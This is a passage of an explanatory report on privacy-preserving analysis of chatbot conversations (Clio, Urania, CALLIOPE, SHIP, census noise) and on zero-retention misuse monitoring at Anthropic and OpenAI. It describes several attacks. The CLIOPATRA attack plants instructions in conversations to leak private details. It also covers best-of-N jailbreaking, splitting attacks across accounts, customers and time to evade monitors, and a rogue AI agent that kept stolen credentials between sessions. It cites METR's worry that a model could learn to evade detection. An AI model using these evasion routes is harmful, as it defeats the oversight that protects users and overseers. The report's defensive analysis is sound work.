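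The amount of noise does not depend on the size of the count. An error of 14 hardly matters if the true count is 60,000, but an error of even 1.4 makes a count of 3 nearly useless.

### How budgets add up

Now suppose the company publishes the same count every week for a year, with fresh noise at $\varepsilon=1$ each time. A reader who averages the 52 figures reduces the typical error from 1.4 to 0.2, which is easily enough to tell 59 from 60.

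Under basic composition, the $\varepsilon$ values of separate releases add up, so the year's reports together have an $\varepsilon$ of 52. The corresponding factor is about $4\times10^{22}$, which is too large to provide a meaningful guarantee. To keep the whole year at $\varepsilon=1$, the company would have to give each report an $\varepsilon$ of 1/52. The noise would then have a standard deviation of 74, which is more than the count itself.

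Tighter accounting gives a smaller total $\varepsilon$ when each release has a small $\varepsilon$. For example, 52 reports at $\varepsilon=0.1$ each add up to 5.2 under basic composition, but about 3.7 under a tighter method that allows a $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$. At $\varepsilon=1$ per report, that method gives no improvement.

Each new question an analyst asks also uses some of the privacy budget, so if the total is fixed, every other answer has to become less accurate.

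The weekly reports would be much safer if each covered only that week's conversations, because each conversation would then affect only one report and its $\varepsilon$ would stay at 1. But a person who used the chatbot every week would still affect all 52 reports.

### One conversation or one person

The definition protects one record, and the publisher decides what counts as a record. If each record is one conversation, the guarantee for a person with $k$ conversations weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $k\varepsilon$.

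This matters because some people use chatbots a lot. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The histories contained 1.24 million messages, about 1,170 per person, and 34.5% of the messages included personal information. If a typical conversation had ten messages, the average volunteer would have had 117 conversations. If each conversation were protected at $\varepsilon=1$, the formal guarantee for that person would be only $\varepsilon=117$. Someone who asked about the same illness in most of those conversations would have almost no guarantee against a reader learning of it.

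To protect people instead of individual conversations, a company has to limit how many conversations each person can contribute. If it counts up to five per user, it needs five times as much noise for the same $\varepsilon$. If it counts only one, it needs no extra noise but discards most of heavy users' conversations.

Google has done this for its Recorder app, which transcribes speech on Pixel phones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how a small model sorts transcripts into topics such as reminders and business meetings, and software then adds noise to the counts. The published example protects each user at $\varepsilon=1$. The output is one set of totals for a list of topics, which is much simpler than what Clio produces.

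### How Urania works

Urania is a version of Clio with formal guarantees. Liu, Cohen and colleagues designed it at Google (*URANIA*, 2025) to write descriptions of clusters under differential privacy, something Tamkin and colleagues had considered difficult.

Urania starts much as Clio does. A model summarizes each conversation in up to 20 words, and a program turns the summary into an embedding. Urania does not publish the summaries or the embeddings.

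Urania then finds cluster centers with a private form of k-means. In ordinary k-means, one unusual conversation can shift a center toward it. The private form adds enough noise that no single conversation can move the centers much. Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest center but keeps these assignments secret.

Next, Urania counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise, and drops any cluster whose noisy count is below a minimum. The noise occasionally raises an empty cluster's count above the minimum. Urania gives such a cluster random keywords, so a published cluster does not prove that anyone belongs to it.

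For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Maria's conversation might get "taxes", "debt" and "marriage" if those words are on the list, but it could not get "undeclared night shifts". Urania counts how often each keyword appears in the cluster, adds noise, and keeps the most frequent ones. One conversation can change five of these counts, so the noise has to be five times larger than for a single count, with a standard deviation of about 7 at $\varepsilon=1$.

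Finally, a model writes a title and a description from the surviving keywords alone. It never sees a conversation or a summary.

The total $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the amounts used for the centers, the sizes and the keywords. If the list of 200 keywords comes from private conversations, making the list also adds to the total. In one version, Liu and colleagues avoided this by drawing the list from WildChat, which is already public. More clusters do not raise the total, because each conversation belongs to only one.

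### Why the model's behavior doesn't matter

Urania's guarantee holds whatever the models do, unlike Clio's privacy, which depends on models following their instructions. The CLIOPATRA attack on Clio worked by giving the models different instructions.

Even if a faulty model always chose the five most revealing keywords for Maria's conversation, the conversation would raise at most five counts by one each, and the noise is large enough to hide that. A planted conversation could make the model choose strange keywords for that conversation, but not for Maria's, because the model handles each conversation separately. Planted instructions also could not reach the model that writes the description, because that model receives only keywords from the list.

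The last step relies on a property called post-processing. Once a result is differentially private, no computation on it can weaken the guarantee unless that computation also uses the original data. The final model could therefore write anything about the keywords, including an invented accusation, without revealing more about Maria than the noisy counts already did.

The same reasoning applies to analysts' questions. Lagzdin and Ramage point out that even a question designed to single out one Recorder user would not reveal that user's answer. In Clio, staff have to catch such questions by reading them.

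Ordinary software has to enforce the limits. If a program just asked the model for five keywords from the list and accepted whatever came back, the proof would no longer apply. The guarantee covers only what the company publishes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not stop an employee or a hacker from reading the stored conversations.

### What Urania loses

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the copy's topics also appeared in Urania's output, and used a model to judge which system described a given conversation better. The totals below include the privacy budget used to make the keyword list.

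| Total ε | Clusters | Topics also found by Urania | Judge preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 300 | 7.8% | 64% |
| 8 | Not reported | 27.1% | 69% |
| 14 | About 3,300 | 46.1% | 65% |
| 17 | About 3,700 | 72.3% | 62% |
| No noise | Not reported | 90.7% | Not reported |

At $\varepsilon=5$, which the paper calls "high privacy", Urania missed more than 90% of topics. It found most topics only at $\varepsilon=17$, where the formal limit on the change in odds is a factor of 24 million. The private k-means step caused most of the damage. It produced fewer centers as the noise increased and placed many of them far from any conversation.

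The judge's preference for Urania is surprising but probably doesn't mean much. When the judge scored the two systems separately on a scale from 1 to 5, both averaged less than 1.4. The copy of Clio also looks better in the paper's examples. For a conversation in which a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the copy's title was "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that a model may rate a broad title as if it were comprehensive, and that people would rate such titles lower.

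### Testing the protection

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the noise improved privacy in practice. They made 100 artificial conversations, one about a sensitive medical matter, and ran each system 200 times, leaving the medical conversation out of half the runs. An attacker tried to identify the runs that included the medical conversation by checking how closely any published description resembled it.

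The attacker's score is how often he would rank a run with the medical conversation above a run without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. He scored 0.58 against the copy of Clio and 0.53 against Urania, which was running at $\varepsilon=21$. With 200 runs, chance could easily move either score by 0.08, so the difference between them is weak evidence that the noise helped. The two scores mainly show that this attack was not very good.

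CLIOPATRA is a much harder test. Annamalai and colleagues ran this attack against a version of Urania that they deliberately made vulnerable by using the list of possible diseases as its keyword list. The table shows how many of the attack's answers were correct, excluding cases in which it gave no answer.

| Models | Urania, ε = 25 | Urania, ε = 50 | Clio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 51% | 100% | 100% |
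| Gemma | 15% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 35% | 58% | 100% |
| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% |

The noise helped because it sometimes made Urania's descriptions include a disease nobody in the cluster had mentioned, so the attacker could no longer trust them. At $\varepsilon=50$ this happened much less often, and with Qwen models it did not protect anyone whose disease the attack reported.

The formal guarantee at $\varepsilon=25$ is almost meaningless, because $e^{25}$ is about 70 billion. It would still hold if someone went from a one-in-a-million suspicion to more than 99.99% certainty. The defense worked better than that against CLIOPATRA because the guarantee covers the worst possible attack, and CLIOPATRA is only one attack. A better one might do far more damage at the same setting. Annamalai and colleagues chose such large values mainly to compare Urania with Clio's privacy grader, and say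 that real deployments don't typically use them.

An ordinary list of 200 general topics would also have blocked most of these leaks without any noise, since it would contain few diseases. That protection comes from the fixed list, as it does with OpenAI's labels, and it has the same drawback, which is that Urania can't describe anything its list doesn't cover.

### A small epsilon by sampling

Google has since used Urania on real traffic with a much smaller $\varepsilon$. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 in which people made or edited images. It reports about 800 clusters and the answers to 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user wanted to change the background. The total $\varepsilon$ for everything in the paper is at most 0.04, with $\delta=0$.

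Random sampling helps to make such a small figure possible. If each conversation has a probability $q$ of being in the sample, and nobody outside knows which ones are, an analysis with parameter $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee of

$$\varepsilon'=\ln\!\left(1+q\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\right).$$

With a sample of one in 400, for example, an analysis at $\varepsilon=2.85$ would reach $\varepsilon'=0.04$.

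Clio also samples conversations at random, but sampling without noise does not achieve this. One in 400 people would still be in the sample with no formal protection, so the definition would hold only with a $\delta$ of 1/400, 250 times the usual $10^{-5}$.

Google's guarantee covers a single conversation. For someone who had 100 conversations in the period, it weakens to $\varepsilon=4$, or a factor of about 55. This guarantee is still far stronger than at any setting where Urania kept most of its topics in the 2025 tests.

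The Google team could not check its results against the original prompts and images, because its privacy rules did not allow anyone to see them. Tucker-Ray and colleagues therefore describe the figures as "directional" rather than precise. Noise also prevented them from comparing the length and wording of prompts exactly across categories. They could still report that users named Rembrandt more often than any other artist. Differential privacy works well for ranking popular names, because the counts at the top are large.

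### Why rare topics suffer most

A new word in a report can reveal that somebody used it, even without a count. Before Urania can add a keyword from private conversations to its list, it therefore has to make sure that enough people used the word. It adds noise to the number of conversations containing the word, and accepts the word only if the result is above a threshold. If each conversation contributes one keyword, the threshold is

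$$\tau=\left\lceil\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+2\delta-1}{(e^{\varepsilon}+1)\,\delta}\right\rceil .$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the threshold is 11, and a word appears only if its noisy count is higher. If each user has one conversation, a word that 12 people used has about a 73% chance of appearing. The chance is 99% with 15 people and 0.2% with 6.

The number of users a word needs rises quickly as protection gets stronger, reaching about 87 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. If each conversation contributes five keywords instead of one, a word needs about 56 users even at $\varepsilon=1$, because the five keywords share the privacy budget.

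Twelve is well below the 50 conversations that Annamalai and colleagues use as an example of Clio's minimum, so a formal guarantee is not always stricter than a simple minimum, at least for a single list of words. The guarantee reduces usefulness more when a system also has to find clusters, count their members and describe them from the same privacy budget.

Differential privacy unavoidably obscures rare topics, because hiding one person is nearly the same task as hiding a topic that only a few people raise. Small language communities and people with uncommon illnesses are the most likely to disappear from the results, along with the small-scale but serious misuse that Clio already tends to miss.

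The loss can also be uneven and hard to see. When Liu and colleagues lowered $\varepsilon$ from 17 to 14, Urania produced 11% fewer clusters but lost 36% of the topics it had found. They think the private clustering may systematically leave out certain kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which from their tests.

### The 2020 census

The largest public argument about these drawbacks concerned the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau decided to use differential privacy after its own attack on the 2010 tables. It kept state populations exact but added noise to the counts for smaller areas, including the blocks that states combine into voting districts.

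Raw noise produces results that users would not accept, such as a block with minus two residents, so the Bureau adjusted the noisy figures to remove negative numbers and make every level add up. These adjustments can bias the counts. Suppose a state has 1,000 empty blocks and the Bureau adds Laplace noise to each count at $\varepsilon=1$. About half the results will be negative and become zero, while the rest stay positive. The empty blocks gain about 500 residents in total, and because the state total is fixed, other places must lose the same number. The Bureau's method was more sophisticated, but in its early test data small places still tended to gain people and large ones to lose them.

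The noise was most noticeable in very small places. Monowi, Nebraska, is known for having one resident, but the published census figure was two. The Bureau advised people not to rely on figures for single blocks and to combine blocks instead.

Many users objected. The National Congress of American Indians warned that noise could distort the counts that small tribal nations use for planning and funding. Alabama sued in March 2021, arguing that the state was entitled to accurate figures for drawing its districts, and 16 other states supported it. That June, three federal judges refused to block the method.

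Christopher Kenny, Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested how well the Bureau's April 2021 trial data worked for redistricting. They found that the data tended to undercount racially or politically mixed areas, and that the errors made it harder to draw districts of equal population or judge whether a map was fair. The trial data used a total $\varepsilon$ of 12.2. After complaints about accuracy, the Bureau raised it to 19.61 for the final redistricting tables.

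That corresponds to a factor of more than 300 million, so critics could reasonably ask how much protection the guarantee still provided. But the Bureau had to divide the budget among many tables and geographic levels, so any one figure received only a small part of it. The tests of CLIOPATRA also show that a system with a weak formal limit can still provide useful protection against a particular attack.

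Kenny and colleagues returned to the question in 2024 and found that the new method was about as accurate as the swapping it had replaced. The errors were generally no larger than those from other sources, such as people not answering the census, but they could be substantial in places with few residents. Some of the anger in 2021 was therefore about errors that had existed for decades. Nobody outside the Bureau could measure the errors from swapping because it had never revealed how many households it swapped, but it did publish how much noise it added in 2020.

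### After Urania

At least three successors to Urania appeared in the fall of 2026, each aimed at a different weakness.

CALLIOPE, also from Google, drops the private k-means step. A model writes keywords for each conversation, and the software adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the words whose noisy counts pass a threshold. A second model uses those words to propose topics, and the system then sorts conversations into the topics one at a time. The process repeats within each topic to find narrower ones. If the privacy setting is so strict that no keywords pass the threshold, the second model proposes topics from its general knowledge, which still gives a sensible list.

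In *CALLIOPE*, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) compared the two systems on six public collections of short texts, such as banking questions and movie reviews, with privacy budgets as low as $\varepsilon=0.1$. At the strictest settings, Urania could not produce a reasonable number of clusters or describe them well. CALLIOPE's descriptions made it easier to tell which cluster a text belonged to, even though the tests gave Urania twice the privacy budget. The two systems grouped similar texts about equally well. Running CALLIOPE on a million short texts costs about $175, compared with $40 for Urania.

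SHIP begins with the questions analysts want to answer. It identifies the facts about each conversation needed to answer them, such as the task and the requested format, and builds a tree of categories for each fact. It then publishes a table of artificial conversations whose statistics resemble those of the real ones, so analysts can look for connections between facts without using more of the privacy budget.

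In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) gave a model only the published output and asked it questions about WildChat. At $\varepsilon=1$, it answered 63% correctly with SHIP's output and 6% with Urania's. The comparison favors SHIP, which was designed for such questions, whereas Urania was designed for open-ended browsing. The answers used for grading also came from three-level trees like SHIP's, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may have helped it. SHIP's score fell to 53% at $\varepsilon=5$, although less noise should have raised it, so differences of ten points may not mean much.

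SHIP also shows how hard it is to recover rare topics. Categories that few people mention fail the privacy threshold, so a model suggests extra categories that seem likely for this kind of data. Conversations can then be sorted into a rare category if it was predictable, but a model is unlikely to suggest a kind of fraud that nobody has seen before.

Both CALLIOPE and SHIP still protect one record at a time. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, offers a way to protect a whole user. His system, DP-SPIN, measures a list of concepts chosen in advance, and each text can add a total weight of at most 1 across them. It adds up all of a user's texts and, if the total weight exceeds a limit $B$, shrinks it to $B$. If $z$ is the list of the user's weights and $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is their sum, the user contributes

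$$\frac{B\,z}{\max(B,\lVert z\rVert_1)}.$$

Someone with 1,000 conversations therefore has no more influence than someone with $B$ of them. With $B=5$ and $\varepsilon=1$, Laplace noise on each concept would have a standard deviation of about 7. A larger $B$ would need more noise, while a smaller one would understate whatever heavy users do most. Razeghi tested the user-level version on Amazon and Yelp reviews, and reviewers may write far less often than people talk to a chatbot.

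## Can misuse be detected if the company keeps no readable data?

An AI company can search for misuse across many conversations without any employee reading them, but somebody has to store the conversations and software has to read them. Differential privacy does not remove that need, because it protects what a company publishes, not what it keeps. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a system that lets business customers store the conversations themselves. Neither company explained in detail at the time how its software would read text that its staff could not. The systems do not cover consumer accounts.

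### Why checking one request at a time is not enough

Under zero data retention, the provider uses classifiers to check each request as it arrives and keeps nothing afterward. An attacker can get past this by splitting the work into harmless-looking steps. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

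Some invented numbers show what a system gains by connecting the questions. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers ask about software weaknesses, remote access and security tools ten times as often as other people do. If the three habits are independent of each other, then

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times r_1\times r_2\times r_3,$$

where each $r$ is 10. One such question raises the chance that the account belongs to an attacker from 0.01% to 0.1%. All three raise it to about 9%, which is a good reason to investigate and a poor reason to ban anyone. The real gain would be smaller, because people who defend computer systems for a living also ask all three.

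Other attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times, hoping the model will eventually comply. Agents can also carry an attack from one session to the next. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

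A system has to store something to detect any of this, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). In principle, it could store only a label for each request, such as "asked about remote access", which reveals much less than the text. But the company could not then search old requests for a method of attack it has only just discovered. The designs Anthropic and OpenAI announced both keep the full conversations somewhere.

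### What can happen to stored conversations

A hacker can steal stored conversations, an employee can misuse them, and a court can demand them. The best-known court demand came in 2025, in the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* recounts that the court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new logs ended that September.

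In November 2025 a magistrate judge went further in a second order, telling OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, so that the Times and other publishers could search them for copies of their articles. OpenAI objected that almost none of the conversations were related to the case, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

The recipients are lawyers and experts who must keep the material confidential, so the users are much safer than AOL's were. But even a low error rate could leave identifying details in many of the 20 million conversations. If 10% of them originally contained such details, as in Anthropic's check of Claude conversations, and the software missed something in one in 50 of those, 40,000 conversations would still contain identifying details.

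The strongest argument for keeping no data is that a court cannot order a company to produce data it does not have. OpenAI said that the preservation order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because the company never had their data.

### Thirty days of storage

In June 2026, Anthropic decided that its strongest models were too risky to offer without storing customers' data. From June 9, it kept every prompt and reply for 30 days when customers used Claude Fable 5 or the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule now also covers versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both models. Businesses with existing zero-retention contracts could keep using older models as before, but had to turn on storage to use the new ones.

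By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and the software records each access in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days, except those its systems have flagged or the law requires it to keep. It can hold flagged material for up to two years.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, refused to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have stored the questions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes companies' practical objections. A company that lets another firm hold its data may have to notify all of its customers and change its contracts. Law firms, banks and drug companies also work under rules that limit who may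 see privileged documents, unpublished financial information or reports of side effects, and those rules do not give access to reviewers at Anthropic.

In a risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but that it was "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

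### Moving the conversations to the customer

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026), OpenAI instead promised to keep offering zero retention. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across requests while the customer keeps the conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, and that the Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

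After consulting more than 100 customers, including security chiefs from the largest American banks, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications.

The two designs are similar, except in who learns about an alert.

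| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | The customer's own cloud account | The customer's own systems, or encrypted on OpenAI's servers |
| Who controls the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What reads the conversations | Automated monitoring run by Anthropic or a cloud provider | OpenAI's automated systems |
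| What the customer receives | A "Safety Case" without prompts or replies | The full alert |
| What the provider's staff receive | Nothing specified in the announcement | The alert's category and severity |
| Who investigates | The customer's security team | The customer, while OpenAI decides whether to act against the account |
| How the customer appeals | No procedure in the announcement | By choosing to show OpenAI the relevant conversations |

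The table describes Anthropic's design with every option turned on. Customers choose separately whether to store the data themselves, use their own keys, and have only software review it. If a company chose only to store the data itself, Anthropic's reviewers could presumably still read its flagged conversations.

OpenAI's design makes an exception for child sexual abuse material because American law requires companies to report apparent cases. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible cases, and staff review them by hand, even for customers with zero retention.

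Before Anthropic's announcement, Gogia summed up the disagreement by saying that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards goes further than OpenAI's design because Anthropic sends the alert to the customer too.

### What has shipped

Anthropic released its system to customers as a public beta in late November. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and replies on their own servers. The beta is open to customers who use Claude directly or through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, and support for Microsoft's Foundry service is planned. For customers on Bedrock or Google's cloud, Amazon or Google runs the monitoring, and the data never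 leaves that company's systems.

OpenAI planned to begin its rollout in September and publish a technical white paper at the same time. At its developer conference on September 29, it presented a wider program called Private Intelligence. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) explains that the program has two parts: zero data retention with Private Safety Processing, and Private Inference. OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of customers on November 25. The feature is in alpha and has no published price. Neither 凤凰网 nor Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, says whether the white paper has been published or how many customers use Private Safety Processing.

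Zero retention protects a conversation only after the model has replied. Until then, the text sits in the memory of OpenAI's machines, where an administrator or a hacker with enough access could copy it. Private Inference is meant to prevent this by running the model inside isolated hardware.

### What the customer's key does

An AI provider's software may still be able to access a customer's data when the customer holds the encryption key. Anthropic, for example, lets an organization create a key in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and uses that key to encrypt the organization's data. The cloud provider records each use of the key, so the customer can see when Anthropic's systems use it. The customer can also revoke the key.

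Software cannot recognize an attack in text it cannot read, so the monitoring program has to decrypt the conversations first. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a promise that employees can't see the data is therefore different from a promise that the company's systems can't. Encryption helps against a thief who copies the stored files, but much less against somebody who can change the monitoring program.

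Cryptographers have ways to compute on data without decrypting it, but *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on private use of language models, finds that these methods are still too slow at the scale of language models. Companies have turned to special hardware instead.

### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing runs a program in a part of the machine that even the machine's operator cannot look into. The hardware encrypts the program's memory and isolates it from everything else on the computer. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sketches such a system for AI models. It follows the industry definition, which also requires the isolated environment to be "attested".

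Attestation lets someone outside a machine check what software is running on it. Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot for its staff and encrypts the stored conversations with its own key. It wants only the provider's monitoring program to be able to read them.

The provider loads the program into the isolated part of a machine. The processor calculates a short fingerprint of the program's code and signs it with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. The hospital's key service checks the signature to confirm that the message came from genuine hardware, and compares the fingerprint with that of the version the hospital approved. It sends the key only if both are right, and encrypts it so that it can be opened only inside the isolated environment. If an engineer had changed one line to save copies of the conversations, the fingerprint would be different and the service would not send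 the key. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) compares the environment to a vault that must be shown to be untampered before anyone puts data in it.

The fingerprint identifies the program but does not show that the program is harmless. If the approved version copied whole conversations into its alerts, it would still pass the check every time. The hospital therefore needs someone it trusts to examine the code, and to examine it again after each update, because every update changes the fingerprint. This review is especially awkward for a monitoring program, because its developers will want to update it within hours of learning about a new attack and will not want attackers to read its instructions.

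Restricting the form of the alert provides some protection even if the code is faulty. If OpenAI receives only one of 20 categories and one of five levels of severity, there are 100 possible alerts, and each can carry about as much information as a single typed character. A faulty program could not send Maria's story in one alert, though it could leak a little at a time over many. A free-text description written by a model has no such limit, and CLIOPATRA showed that planted text can influence one. The danger is smaller if the description goes only to the customer that already holds the conversations.

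Customers have to trust more than the AI company. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* lists the hardware manufacturer, the outside network operators and the abuse monitoring itself. It says the protection is weaker than end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient can read a message.

It is unclear how much of this applies to either monitoring system. OpenAI describes Private Inference as running in attested environments, but its August preview of Private Safety Processing does not mention confidential computing, and neither does Anthropic's September announcement. OpenAI is at least considering confidential computing for monitoring. Tetali, the engineer who leads its work on private infrastructure, proposes using it with remote attestation for safety checks in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, and names appeals, incidents and software updates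 among the unsolved problems.

### When the customer is the culprit

An alert to the customer is useful when the customer is the victim. If someone steals a nurse's password and uses St Brigid's account to plan an attack, the hospital's security team can recognize the intrusion more easily than the provider can, because the team knows who works there and what they do. The same is true if an employee breaks the rules, or if an AI agent starts breaking into the hospital's databases.

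Alerting the customer is worse than useless when the organization itself is planning the harm, because the culprits learn which of their activities the software has flagged. Anthropic's announcement does not explain what happens if a customer ignores an alert. The company offers the system only to eligible organizations, and a large bank, for example, is unlikely to be a front for a weapons program. But businesses can pass access on to others. The virus-research platform that Anthropic found in May reached Claude through a service with zero retention, and Anthropic's temporary arrangement allows some products built on Claude to offer zero retention to their own business customers. Under that arrangement, Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check each request, and the company can withdraw the option after misuse.

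OpenAI keeps more power to act because it learns the category and severity of each alert and can close the account, but it gives up the evidence. In the invented example, an account that had asked all three questions was still 91% likely to be innocent, and OpenAI's staff could not open the conversations to check. To clear its name, an innocent customer would have to hand over the conversations that the system was supposed to keep private, and a guilty customer could get around this by handing over only harmless ones.

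A customer misusing the model might also tamper with the records, since it controls the storage. A provider could guard against this by keeping a short fingerprint of each conversation, which would show whether the text had later been changed without revealing it. Neither company says in its announcement whether its system keeps such fingerprints, or what happens if a customer deletes its logs before the software has read them.

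Gogia says that zero retention moves the burden of investigation rather than removing it. A bank with a large security department can take that on, but a small company may get an alert that nobody there can assess.

### Attacks spread across customers

Storing each customer's records separately may also hide an attack spread across many customers. Suppose someone steals passwords at 30 companies and sends 300 variations of one prompt, ten through each company's account. A program that looks for 50 similar requests would miss the attack because each company's records contain only ten.

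A program that could search all 30 stores together would catch this, but its access to every customer's conversations would make it a more valuable target. Neither company has said in its announcement whether its software compares customers, though OpenAI lists coordination "across accounts" among the risks that make wider monitoring necessary. An attacker who divides the work between Claude on Amazon and Claude on Google would be using two systems run by different companies.

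Attackers can also spread their work over time. Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of traffic, and the retention period is still 30 days, so two steps taken 40 days apart would never be in the window together. A longer window would catch more of these attacks but also leave more text to steal.

The provider may still be able to link accounts through payment cards or IP addresses, but those records are also a privacy risk. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" covers these records and the safety signals as well as the conversations, and which countries' authorities could access the servers.

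When customers store the conversations, the provider also can't study them in other ways. Pogorelec reports that only automated safety monitoring may read the text on the provider's side, and that nobody may use it to train models or classifiers. Anthropic therefore presumably can't include these conversations in research with Clio or train its classifiers on the attacks that the monitoring finds.

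The legal benefit is uncertain. A court could still demand the records from the customer. American courts can also make a party produce documents it controls but someone else stores, so a plaintiff might argue that an AI company controls logs its software can read. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has addressed this question, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

### Consumer accounts

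If Maria writes to Claude from her own account, none of these arrangements apply. Anthropic stored conversations from its Free, Pro and Max plans before the June rule and still does. OpenAI's zero retention does not cover ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, and Private Safety Processing does not change their settings. The same question about a tax debt could therefore sit in storage controlled by St Brigid's if Maria asked it at work, or by the AI company if she asked it at home.

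The new monitoring systems would be hard to extend to individuals. Most people have nowhere to store their logs and no security team to receive an alert, and an alert about a person's misuse would go to that same person. The 2024 spam network ran on free consumer accounts, so monitoring that relied on users to investigate themselves would not have stopped it.

Isolated hardware does not have this problem, since it protects the text during processing without any action by the user. Apple, Google and Meta already run systems of this kind, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. The OpenAI employee leading the Private Inference pilot called it a first step toward "private intelligence for everyone", but OpenAI has not given a date for its general release, even to businesses.

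## Who can check the claims about privacy and safety?

For the most part, only the companies that make these claims can check them. An outsider can search published clusters for private details, but nobody can tell whether the descriptions are true, or what the company left out, without reading the conversations. Statistical agencies often deal with this problem by letting approved researchers see the records under supervision. Anthropic tried something more limited in 2026, when it ran studies for three outside teams and had a fourth group attack the results.

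Suppose Anthropic publishes the cluster that includes Maria's conversation, with its count of 140. A journalist can confirm that the text contains no names, but not that there were 140 conversations or that they were about tax. Omissions are the hardest to check, because nothing in the release would show her whether Anthropic had decided not to publish another cluster that Clio produced, such as one in which Claude gave people bad tax advice.

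Safety claims have the same weakness. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) noted that OpenAI's monitoring had caught relevant incidents inside the company. But METR warned that it might worry more if a later model seemed to behave much better, because that model might have learned to evade detection. Ruling that out would take "deep access to internal systems", which a traditional pre-release test does not provide.

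### The terms of the pilot

Anthropic chose the teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR because it already knew them and they had expertise it lacked. Its staff helped the teams adapt their questions for Clio. After trial runs on WildChat and a final round of changes, Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the studies, and Clio ran each study on about 250,000 conversations.

Stanford and Oxford received results from Claude.ai conversations, and METR received results from conversations in the coding tool Claude Code. All the conversations came from personal accounts, so the studies do not cover business customers. METR's results cover only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

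The contracts let Anthropic review the work for four things: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Anthropic could not block a finding for being embarrassing. It did ask for some corrections to the teams' descriptions of Clio's methods. OpenAI likewise reviews outside assessors' detailed reports for confidentiality and accuracy before the assessors publish them. Such a review is reasonable because the company knows its own system best, but that also makes it hard for an outsider to prove that a requested correction was wrong.

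The share of clusters that Anthropic's staff redacted or removed before handing over the results differed between the studies.

| Study | Open-ended clusters affected | Conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic says it shared most clusters about misuse and withheld those that described how people had gotten around its safeguards. It told the teams which clusters it had changed, with a brief reason for each.

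The affected clusters were larger than average in all three studies, and more than twice as large in Stanford's. Suppose a share $r$ of conversations is missing from a release, and a behavior appears in a share $p$ of the rest. Its true share could then be anywhere between

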